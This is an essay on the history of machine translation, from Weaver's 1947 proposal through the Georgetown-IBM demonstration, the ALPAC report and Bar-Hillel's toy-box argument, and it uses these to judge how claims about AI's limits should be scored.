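# What past impossibility arguments about machine translation teach about forecasting AI

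## Machine translation and the claims made about its limits

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language to another. Google Translate alone processes hundreds of billions of words a day in more than 100 languages, according to *Machine Translation*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026). Most users want to read something in a language they do not know, such as a recipe or a newspaper article. Professional translators more often use the output as a draft and correct it, a practice called post-editing.

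The idea of machine translation is about as old as the computer. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested it in a letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in March 1947, and scientists argued in print for the next 25 years about how far it could go. Some expected working systems within a few years. The US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, ALPAC (1966), expected none soon. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) made the best-known argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He held that no program could match a qualified translator without human help, because translating takes knowledge of the world that a computer would not have.

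People now make the same kind of claim about AI systems in general. The translation claims are old enough to check, so they can help anyone who has to judge the new ones. Checking them fairly requires a rough idea of how the machines worked and careful attention to what each person claimed.

### What a translator has to decide

A translator reads a text in a source language and writes one with the same meaning in a target language. This involves choosing words, which is the harder part, and rearranging them. For example, "He wrote a letter to a friend" becomes something like "friend to letter wrote" in Japanese, with the verb at the end and no "he".

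Linguists use the term lexical ambiguity when one word has several meanings that need different translations. German, for instance, uses *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for one outside. A translator would use *Wand* in "She hung the calendar on the wall" and *Mauer* in "The prisoners climbed over the wall." Neither sentence mentions indoors or outdoors, so the translator chooses by knowing where calendars hang and what surrounds a prison. Such facts, which the text assumes but does not state, are called world knowledge.

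The right translation of a word often depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the English "leg", which in French is *patte* on an animal, *pied* on a chair and *étape* on a journey. Sometimes the sentence doesn't contain the information the translator needs. Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother, so translating "my brother called" in the usual way requires knowing which brother it was. Japanese and Chinese also often leave out pronouns that English requires, so the translator has to work out who did what.

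Early machines could not make many of these choices, and some printed the alternatives instead. ALPAC reproduced one system's version of a Russian article on space biology, in which the seeds that went into orbit included "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree", because Russian uses one word for both the vegetable and the weapon. The same passage ends with scientists from the countries of the "world/peace", another pair that shares a single Russian word. Any reader of English can strike out the wrong alternative at once without consulting a rule.

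### Rules, statistics and neural networks

At the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in June 1952, Bar-Hillel (1952, *Mechanical Translation*) asked the audience to imagine translating between two languages they didn't understand. They would need instructions for splitting words into stems and endings, a dictionary of stems, and instructions for what the endings do and how to order the result. Even with all three, they would usually be left with many candidate sentences and no way to choose among them, which Bar-Hillel compared to a secretary checking a sum six times and handing over six results.

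Rule-based translation was the main method from the 1950s until about 1990. People wrote a large bilingual dictionary and rules for word order. Later they also wrote whole grammars, which the computer used to analyse the source sentence before building one in the target language. Some of these systems stayed in use for many years. According to Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, the US Air Force installed one called Systran in 1970, and Météo, which translated Canadian weather reports, arrived in 1976.

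Statistical translation began around 1990 with a group at IBM and dominated research by the turn of the century. The computer estimated probabilities from large collections of translated text, such as the English and French proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. It then chose the most probable translation, without using a hand-written rule for a word like "wall".

Neural translation, dominant since about 2016, uses a neural network that learns the whole task from sentences paired with their translations. The network's encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. Its decoder uses those numbers and what it has already written to produce the translation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training adjusts the network to raise P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the words y of a human translation given the words x of the source. Researchers built the first modern versions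 between 2013 and 2015, and Google had one in service in 2016.

Language models learn to predict text. Large language models (LLMs) translate on request, although their makers did not build them only for that. Nearly all of them use the Transformer, a 2017 network design that came out of translation research, as *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) emphasises. LLMs have since taken over much of machine translation. The organisers of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, compare systems by human judgement. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, including 36 submitted by entrants and 24 that the organisers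 collected from language models and online translation services.

A current entry in a translation competition can consist almost entirely of prompting language models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used language models to draft and refine several versions of each passage, and then to compare the versions in pairs and vote. General-purpose models have also outscored dedicated translation products. In tests by the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), reported in *Hy-MT3*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 92 points out of 100 and Microsoft Translator averaged 71, as scored by other language models.

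### The four parts of a claim

Every claim about what machines cannot translate has four parts: a target, a class of machine, the resources the machine may use, and a time period. Authors often leave one or two of these unstated, and readers then fill them in differently.

Targets for machine translation have varied enormously in the quality expected and the kind of text covered. Weaver's was modest. In the letter to Wiener, which Hutchins quotes at length in *The precursors and the pioneers*, Weaver wrote that a machine would be worthwhile even if it translated only scientific material and the result was "inelegant (but intelligible)". Bar-Hillel's target in 1960, fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), was far higher. "Fully automatic" meant that no person edited the text before or after the machine translated it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*,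 Bar-Hillel (1960) judged "high quality" against the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and compared "averages only".

Others doubted that a single standard of quality would suit every use. ALPAC wanted quality to match the requester's needs. It held that a flawless translation for a handful of readers wasted money, and that a poor one wasted more if the archive needed a good one. Lehmann and Stachowitz's 1971 study for the US Air Force, *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, drew on 20 expert consultants, who could not agree on what "high quality" meant. American scientists readily understood even crude translations of Russian papers, according to one contributor, who directed Russian–English machine translation at Oak Ridge, but a publisher would have rejected the same translations.

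Bar-Hillel came to share this view. In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), he admitted to having used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", when it ought to depend on the user and the situation. This was a significant concession, because the phrase is half of the target in his 1960 argument.

The class of machine may be as narrow as "systems that follow hand-written rules" or as wide as "any program". Resources are whatever the machine may draw on, such as a dictionary, a grammar, a million translated sentences, an encyclopedia or a human editor. In one paragraph of the 1952 address, Bar-Hillel gave three verdicts, which are consistent because the resources or the target changed each time. He thought a machine with an ordinary dictionary of stems could not arrive at one definite translation. With an enormous dictionary of phrases,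 it could in principle, though hardly in practice. If the texts came from a narrow enough field, something close to a single translation might be practicable.

Suppose someone had written in 1970, "Before 1980, no computer that follows hand-written rules will translate weather reports from English into French well enough for regular use." That claim is false, because Météo did it. It would be true if it were about novels, or about weather reports with an earlier date, say 1975. It would also be true if it were about computers that work from the statistics of translated text instead of hand-written rules, since nobody had such a system until about 1990.

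The remaining change is to the machine's resources. If it has a dictionary but no grammar, the claim holds again, because no weather office would have accepted the resulting translations. Two British researchers, Richard Richens and Andrew Booth, tried this approach by hand and with punched cards in the late 1940s. *The precursors and the pioneers* gives an example in which the French for "it is not surprising to find" came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where each "v" stands for a word left untranslated.

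### Four kinds of claim and how to score them

There are four kinds of claims about the limits of machine translation. Economic claims deny that it is worth doing. Dated forecasts place its success inside or outside a stated period. Conditional claims rule out success for machines of a certain kind, or for machines without a certain resource. In-principle claims rule it out for a whole class of machines, whatever the effort. These claims fail in different ways, and much of the confusion about the translation record comes from judging one kind by the standards for another.

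An economic claim is about prices. ALPAC was "puzzled" that agencies should spend large sums on mechanising a trade with fewer than 5,000 workers. It also noted that when Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to post-edit it, and that the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation. Scoring such a claim requires comparing the full cost of machine translation, including editing, with the price of human translation of the same quality at the same date. A machine that works but costs too much does not refute the claim. Cheaper computers can refute it without any advance in method. Bar-Hillel recognised in 1952 that a machine-and-human partnership that could not compete then might do so later, once machines had become cheaper and human labour more expensive.

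A dated forecast can be scored once its date passes, but many forecasts have no date. ALPAC wrote that there had been no unedited machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Five years later, Lehmann and Stachowitz expected quality translations "in the near future". Anyone scoring these forecasts has to choose a deadline and should state it. Ten years seems generous for both. Correct forecasts can also get too much credit. A forecast of "not by 1975" could be scored at the end of 1974, but being right is no evidence that the forecaster understood why, and still less a reason to believe a forecast of "never".

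Conditional claims are harder to test, because good translation alone does not refute them. If the claim is that machines cannot translate well without a certain resource, the counterexample has to be a machine that translates well and lacks the resource. A machine that acquires the resource and then succeeds fits the claim. If the resource is a dictionary of stems, anyone can check whether the machine contains one. It is much harder to check the condition that Bar-Hillel reported in 1971 as almost generally agreed, that high-quality translation is possible only if the machine has understood the text "in an appropriate sense". A defender can always reply that a machine that translates well must have understood. Unless there is some test of understanding other than the translation itself, no result can refute the claim, so it is of no use to a forecaster.

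An in-principle claim is the boldest of the four and the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough, whenever it appears and however much it costs. Failed attempts never prove such a claim. Georgetown's eight years may have made success look less likely, but the work involved particular people trying particular methods on the computers of the 1950s. Only an argument with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them can establish that something is impossible for every program.

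The counterexample must be fair. Bar-Hillel excluded in advance any "completely arbitrary and ad hoc procedure" whose futility the next example would expose. This seems reasonable, because a program that was given the answer to one famous sentence refutes nothing unless it also gets new sentences right. A claim about quality in general takes more to refute. Bar-Hillel's standard was an average, so neither one excellent page nor one bad error settles the question. Refuting the claim requires a system whose unedited output, over a fair sample of texts, is as good as an average qualified translator's.

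An author can make several kinds of claim in one argument. Within about a page, Bar-Hillel wrote that FAHQT was a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future", that "I know of no program" able to translate certain simple sentences correctly, and that "no existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of one ambiguous word in a sentence about a child's toy box. The first claim is a forecast with a time limit, and it may well come out true if "foreseeable future" covers twenty or thirty years. The second describes what one well-informed person knew in 1960, and there is little reason to doubt it. The third has no time limit, so a program that could settle the word's meaning would count against it as much in 2026 as in 1961.

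## Early forecasts: the hopes of 1949 to 1954 and the American verdict of 1966

### Weaver's question and Wiener's answer

In his letter to Wiener, Weaver asked whether machine translation was possible. He wrote that UNESCO was appalled by how much it had to translate. He believed that wartime code-breakers could solve messages without knowing the language they were written in, and he wondered whether translation might be a similar problem. On this view, a Russian article was "really written in English" and then put into code.

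In the letters that Weaver and Wiener (1947) exchanged that spring, Wiener objected that the boundaries of words in different languages were "too vague", and their connotations too extensive, for any mechanical scheme to look very hopeful. He also doubted that Basic English, a simplified English with a vocabulary of 850 words, would suit a machine, because it puts a huge burden on small words such as "get". Apart from things like reading devices for the blind, he thought mechanising language was "very premature".

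Weaver answered the point about "get" by proposing to treat every pair of words from a 2,000-word vocabulary, such as "get up" or "get over", as a word in its own right. That makes 2,000 × 2,000, or four million entries, which he thought a modern computer could manage. This deals with the size of the dictionary but hardly with Wiener's main worry, because "get over" can still mean climbing a fence or recovering from a cold.

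Wiener was right that machine translation was premature in 1947, and it remained so for many years. His reason was that the boundaries of words are vague, which a dictionary that swaps one word for one word can't handle. But human translators manage despite the same vagueness, so it can't show by itself that a machine would fail.

### The four proposals of 1949

Weaver found it "exceedingly discouraging" that he had failed to interest Wiener, but he persisted. In July 1949 he sent some 200 people a twelve-page memorandum, *Translation*, in which he apologised for his probable naivety and offered four ideas. Research groups soon formed at several American universities, and most traced their start to this memorandum.

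The first idea concerned words with several meanings. A reader who sees a book through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. Weaver argued that if the hole also showed N words on each side, and N were large enough, the reader could decide the central word's meaning without doubt. This is nearly a truism when the hole shows the whole of a well-written book. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases.

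Weaver expected N to vary by subject. It might be zero in an article on a known mathematical subject, very low in chemistry or engineering, and higher in sociology. It might also vary by word, because "he" and "the" need no context and only some nouns, verbs and adjectives are seriously ambiguous. He suggested that the machine might look only at the nearest nouns. People could settle these questions by counting, and Weaver wanted them to start.

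He also saw that a machine could not simply store every context. A vocabulary of V words allows V^(2N+1) possible strings of the required length. For V = 2,000 and N = 2, that is 2,000⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, a number he would have called "horrifying". The machine would need a cleverer way of using the context, and he thought one probably existed. But his argument overlooks that a person looking through the mask also draws on knowledge beyond the visible words, and Bar-Hillel attacked it on this point in 1960.

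The second idea came from logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a machine with a certain kind of feedback loop can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver reasoned that, so far as written language is logical, translation must be "formally solvable". This is an argument that machine translation is possible in principle, and not a strong one, because the theorem covers only what a machine can do once it has the premises. It doesn't establish where a machine would get the premises needed to translate a page of Russian, or how many it would need.

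The third was the code-breaking idea, now supported by Claude Shannon's new mathematical theory of communication. Weaver described a mathematician who had put a Turkish message of about 100 words into cipher. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and didn't know the message was in Turkish, had recovered it almost perfectly. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations. The analogy is loose, because a code-breaker is trying to recover an original text that exists, whereas a Chinese novel has no English original. But Weaver drew a more useful conclusion from it, that translation was a statistical matter and the sensible aim was a process with a known rate of error. He thought such processes were "almost surely attainable", though perfect translation was not.

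Weaver had most hope for the fourth idea. He pictured people in tall towers who could barely hear one another when they shouted across, but who could talk easily in the basement that all the towers shared. Similarly, translation from Chinese to Arabic might go down to some "as yet undiscovered universal language" and then up into Arabic. He warned that mechanising this would first take a tremendous amount of work on the logical structure of languages.

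Weaver attached no dates to his forecasts, so he is hard to fault. He was right that machines would some day produce usable translations with a tolerable number of errors, and his guess that they would do so partly by using neighbouring words was also correct. He was less accurate about the method, since he thought a universal language more promising than statistics. But he limited his target to technical prose and excluded literature from the start, which kept him out of the trouble that others soon got into.

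### Sixty sentences in New York

Léon Dostert directed the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the 1952 conference at MIT as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed an experiment more than theory. He approached Thomas Watson of IBM, whom he knew. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, handled the language side, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

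They showed the result to the press at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechi" came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* and other newspapers ran the story on their front pages the next day.

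The machine had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately. Hutchins (2004) explains how they worked in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers. The codes determined which rule the machine applied and what it looked for in nearby entries. Depending on what it found, the machine chose the first or second equivalent and either kept or reversed the word order.

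Newspapers liked the example of *ugl-*, a stem that the dictionary translated as either "coal" or "angle". The machine translated it as "angle" when the ending was *-a* and as "coal" when the ending was *-ya*. Russian has separate words for the two meanings, and their endings differ in this grammatical case, so the machine could appear to resolve an ambiguity without using any information about coal.

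Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the full list of sentences contained only two verbs that were truly ambiguous in Russian. One of them, *stroyatsya*, means "are constructed" when the subject is roads or houses and "line up" when it is troops. Garvin put one code on "roads" and "houses" and another on "troops", in effect entering a little world knowledge by hand for three nouns. The machine then chose the translation by checking the code on the word before the verb.

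The method used one or two words of context (Weaver's N), and it was fragile even within the demonstration. The subject of "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry" is "science", but the word just before the Russian verb is the one for "compounds", so Garvin attached the code to "compounds".

### Why the sentences misled people

Garvin and Dostert chose the sentences and wrote the rules together. There were no negatives, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the sixty or so sentences came from chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." With extra dictionary entries, the system could have handled other sentences that followed these patterns.

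About twenty sentences dealt with politics, law, military affairs and similar subjects. Journalists mostly quoted these, because "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions" is much more impressive than a sentence about starch. But Hutchins shows that these sentences depended on entries and codes made only for this occasion, which made them the worst evidence of what the machine could do.

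If a person translates one sentence about international understanding correctly, we can fairly expect a decent attempt at the next, because people don't learn Russian one sentence at a time. People who watched the 701 made the same inference about the machine. But with a program like Garvin's, a correct translation shows only that the rules fit that sentence, and the printed English looks the same whether they fit ten sentences or ten million. Observers needed the success rate on sentences that Garvin had not chosen, which the demonstration did not supply.

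The program ran and did what its designers said, so it would be unfair to call it a hoax. Dostert called it a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and the newspapers did report that it used 250 words and six rules. IBM said in its press release that handling this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. That was probably the most informative number of the day, but few reporters mentioned it.

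Other researchers disliked the publicity. But after Soviet scientists read about the demonstration and started their own programme, the CIA began funding Georgetown in 1956 through the National Science Foundation. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### Forecasts from the 1950s

At the demonstration, Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". The five years ended in January 1959. Reitwiesner and Weik (1958) surveyed the field for the US Army in *Survey of the Field of Mechanical Translation of Languages*. They reported in May 1958 that no group expected to be able to translate an arbitrarily chosen text, even in one field of science, for at least another six to twelve months. Some groups did not expect a working program for at least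 a few years. Dostert's forecast failed, even allowing for "may well be", and his own project still relied on human editors in 1962.

Dostert also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules. He was assuming that new words would mostly behave like old ones. The example of *stroyatsya* suggests otherwise, because every noun that can stand before the verb needs the right code, and every new verb with two meanings requires further coding of nouns already in the dictionary. Georgetown dropped the method, so the estimate was never strictly tested. But it came from a system in which hardly any word had more than one meaning, so it reflected little of the difficulty of translating real text.

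Erwin Reifler, who led the research at the University of Washington, made two forecasts in August 1957. He first predicted that in about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance, ending all human work on the input side. This forecast was specific enough to check, and it was clearly wrong. In the mid-1960s the Air Force was still paying typists to key in its Russian texts, at about $4 per 1,000 words. Reifler also predicted that it would "not be very long" before researchers had solved the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages. If we take that to mean within ten years, he was wrong about that too.

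Not everyone shared this confidence. Reitwiesner and Weik found that Harvard and MIT both expected slow progress, while the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation in Los Angeles believed its rules for resolving grammatical ambiguity were practically complete. Many of those surveyed agreed that human editing would become unnecessary once a system was in operation, but they had no such system to base this on. The only settled way to judge a future system was by whether its customers were satisfied.

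### What ALPAC measured

By 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about a decade and wanted advice. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the resulting committee, ALPAC. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. ALPAC's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going "by algorithm from machine-readable source text to useful target text", with no human translation or editing. The definition is strict about the process but doesn't specify what counts as useful, and almost everything depends on that.

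ALPAC had better evidence on this than anyone before it. One study, by the American Institutes for Research, gave readers the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw output from the Air Force's machine, and the same output after post-editing. Compared with readers of the human translation, readers of the two machine versions did as follows.

| Subject | Version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
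|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are real, but smaller than the look of the output suggests. Readers of the unedited output still understood most of what other readers did. In the earth sciences, editing made almost no difference to comprehension, which suggests that the machine's mistakes were not the whole problem.

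John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran a second experiment. He took six English translations, three by people and three by machines, of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought, and drew 144 sentences from each. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing where each one came from. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, though some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones. A 5 meant that the reader could get the general idea, but only "after considerable study".

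Carroll also measured fidelity, by asking how much readers still learned from the original after reading the translation. Those who knew no Russian used a carefully made English version of the original. The two measures agreed almost perfectly, so machine translations that were hard to read had usually lost some of the meaning too.

### The cost of raw output

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by machine and post-editing the output. This cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used thousands of part-time translators working at home, charged the equivalent of about $22, and experts judged its translations better. The average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force's system, mostly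 because of editing and production.

Raw output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but it cost its readers time. ALPAC put this into a formula. With R for the number of readers, the saving per 1,000 words is

S = C_H − C_M − W × R × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, and T_M and T_H are the hours needed to read 1,000 words of each. ALPAC used $21.60, $7.63, $10, 0.16 and 0.08, which gives S = 13.97 − 0.80R. Raw output therefore saves money with up to 17 readers and loses it from the 18th onwards. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of most of its translations, and ALPAC concluded that raw output would lose money heavily.

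The result depends heavily on the reading times. ALPAC assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, a figure from Carroll's experiment, in which people studied single sentences to grade them. In the other study, readers of the machine's output were only 21% slower. That figure moves the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on what "slower" means. It also seems strange to count 175 copies as 175 readers when ALPAC complains elsewhere in the report about translations nobody reads. On the other hand, the formula leaves out misunderstandings, which would count against the machine.

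ALPAC's verdict on post-edited machine translation was sound as an economic claim about the US government in 1965. The government could buy better translations for less money, and there were more translators than work for them. ALPAC's case against raw machine output was weaker and rested mainly on quality.

### Four samples and a comparison

To show the quality of machine translation, ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the article on space biology. The Bunker-Ramo system gave up to five alternatives for a single word, and the Computer Concepts system left many words in Russian. The Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a Georgetown system in use at a European laboratory translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

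ALPAC then set eleven sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system beside these and invited readers to notice that the earlier work was more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1954 system handled only sentences that its designers had prepared, whereas the later ones had to translate an unseen article, and two of the four were still experimental prototypes. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the field had gone backwards. But ALPAC had understood the lesson of the demonstration better than the people who paid for the research. It told its readers that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and it called such results "deceptively encouraging".

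The National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, a surviving draft, already contains the verdict that no machine translation was in immediate prospect and the remark about deceptively encouraging results. Where the samples should be, it has a note that recent examples are "to be filled in". The samples were evidently added to illustrate a conclusion the committee had already reached. That conclusion could still be right, because the draft also cites the reliance on human editors at Georgetown and the Air Force and refers to data from the evaluation. But the samples, which are the most memorable pages of the report, are weaker evidence than they seem.

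### The verdict and its critics

ALPAC worded its main forecast fairly carefully. It found no machine translation "in immediate prospect" but allowed that nobody could guarantee "that we will not suddenly or at least quickly attain machine translation", though it felt this was "very unlikely". The committee gave no probability or date, but it left room for being wrong, which Dostert and Reifler had hardly done. Judged by the ten-year deadline, the forecast was correct for translation of general scientific text at the quality ALPAC had in mind. At one point it described the goal as English that a reader could not tell from an American scientist's own writing, and no system came near that in 1976.

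The forecast does less well if "useful" means that people used the output. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been reading unedited machine translations from Russian for two years when the report appeared, 16 to 20 of them regularly. François Kertesz, who helped run the laboratory's information service, said they were satisfied, although "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The machine was no cheaper than a translator but much faster. ALPAC knew of only two attempts to give readers raw output and thought both had failed.

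Ross Macdonald, who by then directed the Georgetown project, responded to the ALPAC report by forecasting "freely usable" machine translation within four or five years, or by about the start of 1972. The Air Force installed Systran in 1970, which could generously be counted as fulfilling his forecast, though not by ALPAC's standard. Both forecasts concerned the same few years and much the same machines, and the disagreement was largely about how good a translation had to be.

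Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, agreed that machine translation served no useful purpose at the time without post-editing. But he told the committee he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical. He called the timing "anybody's guess" because the necessary basic knowledge did not yet exist. If fully automatic translation proved possible at all, he expected falling computing costs to make it economical.

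Yngve was right, as today's free translation services show. But a forecast of "some day" is hard to prove wrong, so it deserves less credit than one with a date. He deserves more credit for treating the long run as a separate question, which let him be gloomy about the next few years without concluding anything about later progress. His account of what was missing is more doubtful. In 1964 he wrote of a "semantic barrier" and held that adequate translation would have to wait until the machine could "understand" the text. Bar-Hillel reported the same condition in 1971. The success of later systems does not settle whether adequate translation requires understanding.

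### Did the report make itself come true?

ALPAC may have influenced the outcome it forecast, since research is rather likely to fail if nobody pays for it. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and persuaded the public and most other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, people kept quiet about their interest in the subject.

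The report itself, however, recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, including experiments in translation, and Pierce separately suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for it. This was more than the field had been getting. ALPAC's much-quoted figure for past spending was $20 million over ten years, and Hutchins thinks that only $12 or $13 million of that went to American research on machine translation. ALPAC opposed funding the research in the hope of practical translations soon, and readers of the report seem to have remembered only that.

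Funding had also begun to shrink earlier. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown, the largest, received no funding after 1963. The ALPAC report can't have caused any of this. The sponsors had already grown pessimistic after years of poor results, and the report gave them a respectable reason to stop.

A better test is to look at the groups that kept working. The University of Texas ran its project until 1975 under Lehmann and Stachowitz, who remained hopeful, and Wayne State University continued until 1972. Research also went on in Europe and Japan, where ALPAC had no say over budgets. By 1976, none of these groups had a system whose unedited translations of general scientific text matched a human translator's. The cuts are therefore unlikely to be the only reason ALPAC's short-term forecast came true.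 Their effect over twenty or thirty years is much harder to judge, because nobody knows what a well-funded American programme would have tried next.

Systran and Météo are the examples usually cited against ALPAC's verdict. Systran grew out of work that ALPAC had examined. Peter Toma had left Georgetown in 1962 and set up Computer Concepts, and by Hutchins's account the system that produced the sample full of untranslated Russian was a forerunner of Systran. Four years after the report, the Air Force was installing Systran. A reader of that sample in 1966 would hardly have guessed this, which is a good reason not to judge a line of research by one page of its output.

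Météo succeeded in a different way. Weather reports use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so a machine can translate them with few errors, and Canada needs them in two languages every day, so quick translation is valuable. Météo resembled the chemistry half of the 1954 demonstration, except that its restricted text was what people wanted translated. ALPAC had missed this possibility because it studied only the needs of the US government and its scientists, mostly for translation from Russian. The United States was one of the least likely places to find demand, because it was an English-speaking country with a surplus of translators.

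Neither system refutes the statement that general scientific text was out of reach for the moment. But both are evidence against a broader statement near the end of the report, that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Taken by itself, that statement was wrong within ten years. The systems are even stronger evidence against the claim that machine translation would never work, which people came to believe the report had made. ALPAC had not argued for that claim, and its reading tests and cost tables could not have supported it.

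## Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument that good automatic translation is impossible

Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at MIT in May 1951. When the first conference met there a year later, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about $3 million a year. He visited almost all the large American groups that autumn and became convinced that many of them were pursuing an unattainable goal.

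Bar-Hillel had already spent a year arguing from the theory of grammar that good automatic translation was impossible. He then found a simpler argument that needed no linguistics, and wrote it up for a conference in Paris in June 1959 as *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959). He defied "any of the MT experts gathered here" to show where he was wrong, and suggested that if they couldn't, they should stop saying that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was attainable. With some changes, the paper became the third appendix to his 1960 survey of the field.

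Bar-Hillel believed that centres where a machine and a human editor shared the work were nearly within reach, and that government agencies were putting them off while they waited for full automation. To change the agencies' minds, he only had to show that full automation was a long way off, but he argued that good automatic translation was impossible.

### Little John's toy box

The example is a story of four short sentences. Little John is searching for his toy box, and at last he finds it. The third sentence, "The box was in the pen", is the important one. The story ends with John very happy.

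Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. French uses *plume* for the first and *parc* for the second, so a translator has to choose. Everyone who knows English chooses the playpen without noticing the choice. He claimed that no program would enable a computer to do the same. He pointed out that the difficulty lies in working out what the English word means, which the computer must do before it can look for a French one.

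Bar-Hillel argued that readers choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens. To use those facts, readers must also know that a thing is normally smaller than whatever it is in, as Macklovitch (1996) points out in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. A toy box is larger than a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen.

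This reasoning gives a very likely answer but not a certain one. Bar-Hillel wrote that a person using the sentence "under ordinary circumstances" almost certainly means a playpen, but he allowed that the story might be part of a fairy tale or a dream. A machine therefore only has to guess about as well as a reader does, without proving that the box is in a playpen.

### The argument step by step

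Bar-Hillel did not number his premises, but there are six of them:

1. Some simple sentences are clear to any reader although one of their words, taken alone, has several meanings.
2. The surrounding text does not settle the meaning of that word by itself.
3. Readers settle it by knowing facts about the world, such as the relative sizes of things.
4. To settle such words, a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
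5. No machine can have one, because the facts that people know are unlimited, and people infer most of them instead of storing them.
6. A translation as good as a qualified translator's must get such sentences right.

The conclusion is that no machine can translate as well as a qualified translator without human help.

The first three premises support the fourth, and the rest of the argument is a simple deduction. A machine as good as a human translator would get the toy-box sentence and others like it right. To do so, it would need a universal encyclopedia. It can't have one, so it can't be as good as a human translator. This deduction is valid as long as the key phrases keep the same meaning throughout, but two of them are ambiguous. "Getting such sentences right" could mean getting all of them right, or as many as a human translator does. "Having an encyclopedia" could mean storing every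 fact, or being able to work out a fact when a sentence requires it.

### Whether the surrounding text is enough

Bar-Hillel aimed his second premise at Weaver's claim that enough neighbouring words settle a word's meaning. He replied that this holds only for the intelligent readers for whom the text was written. He called it a "fateful fallacy" to assume the same of a computer, and complained that nearly every author in the field had followed Weaver in doing so.

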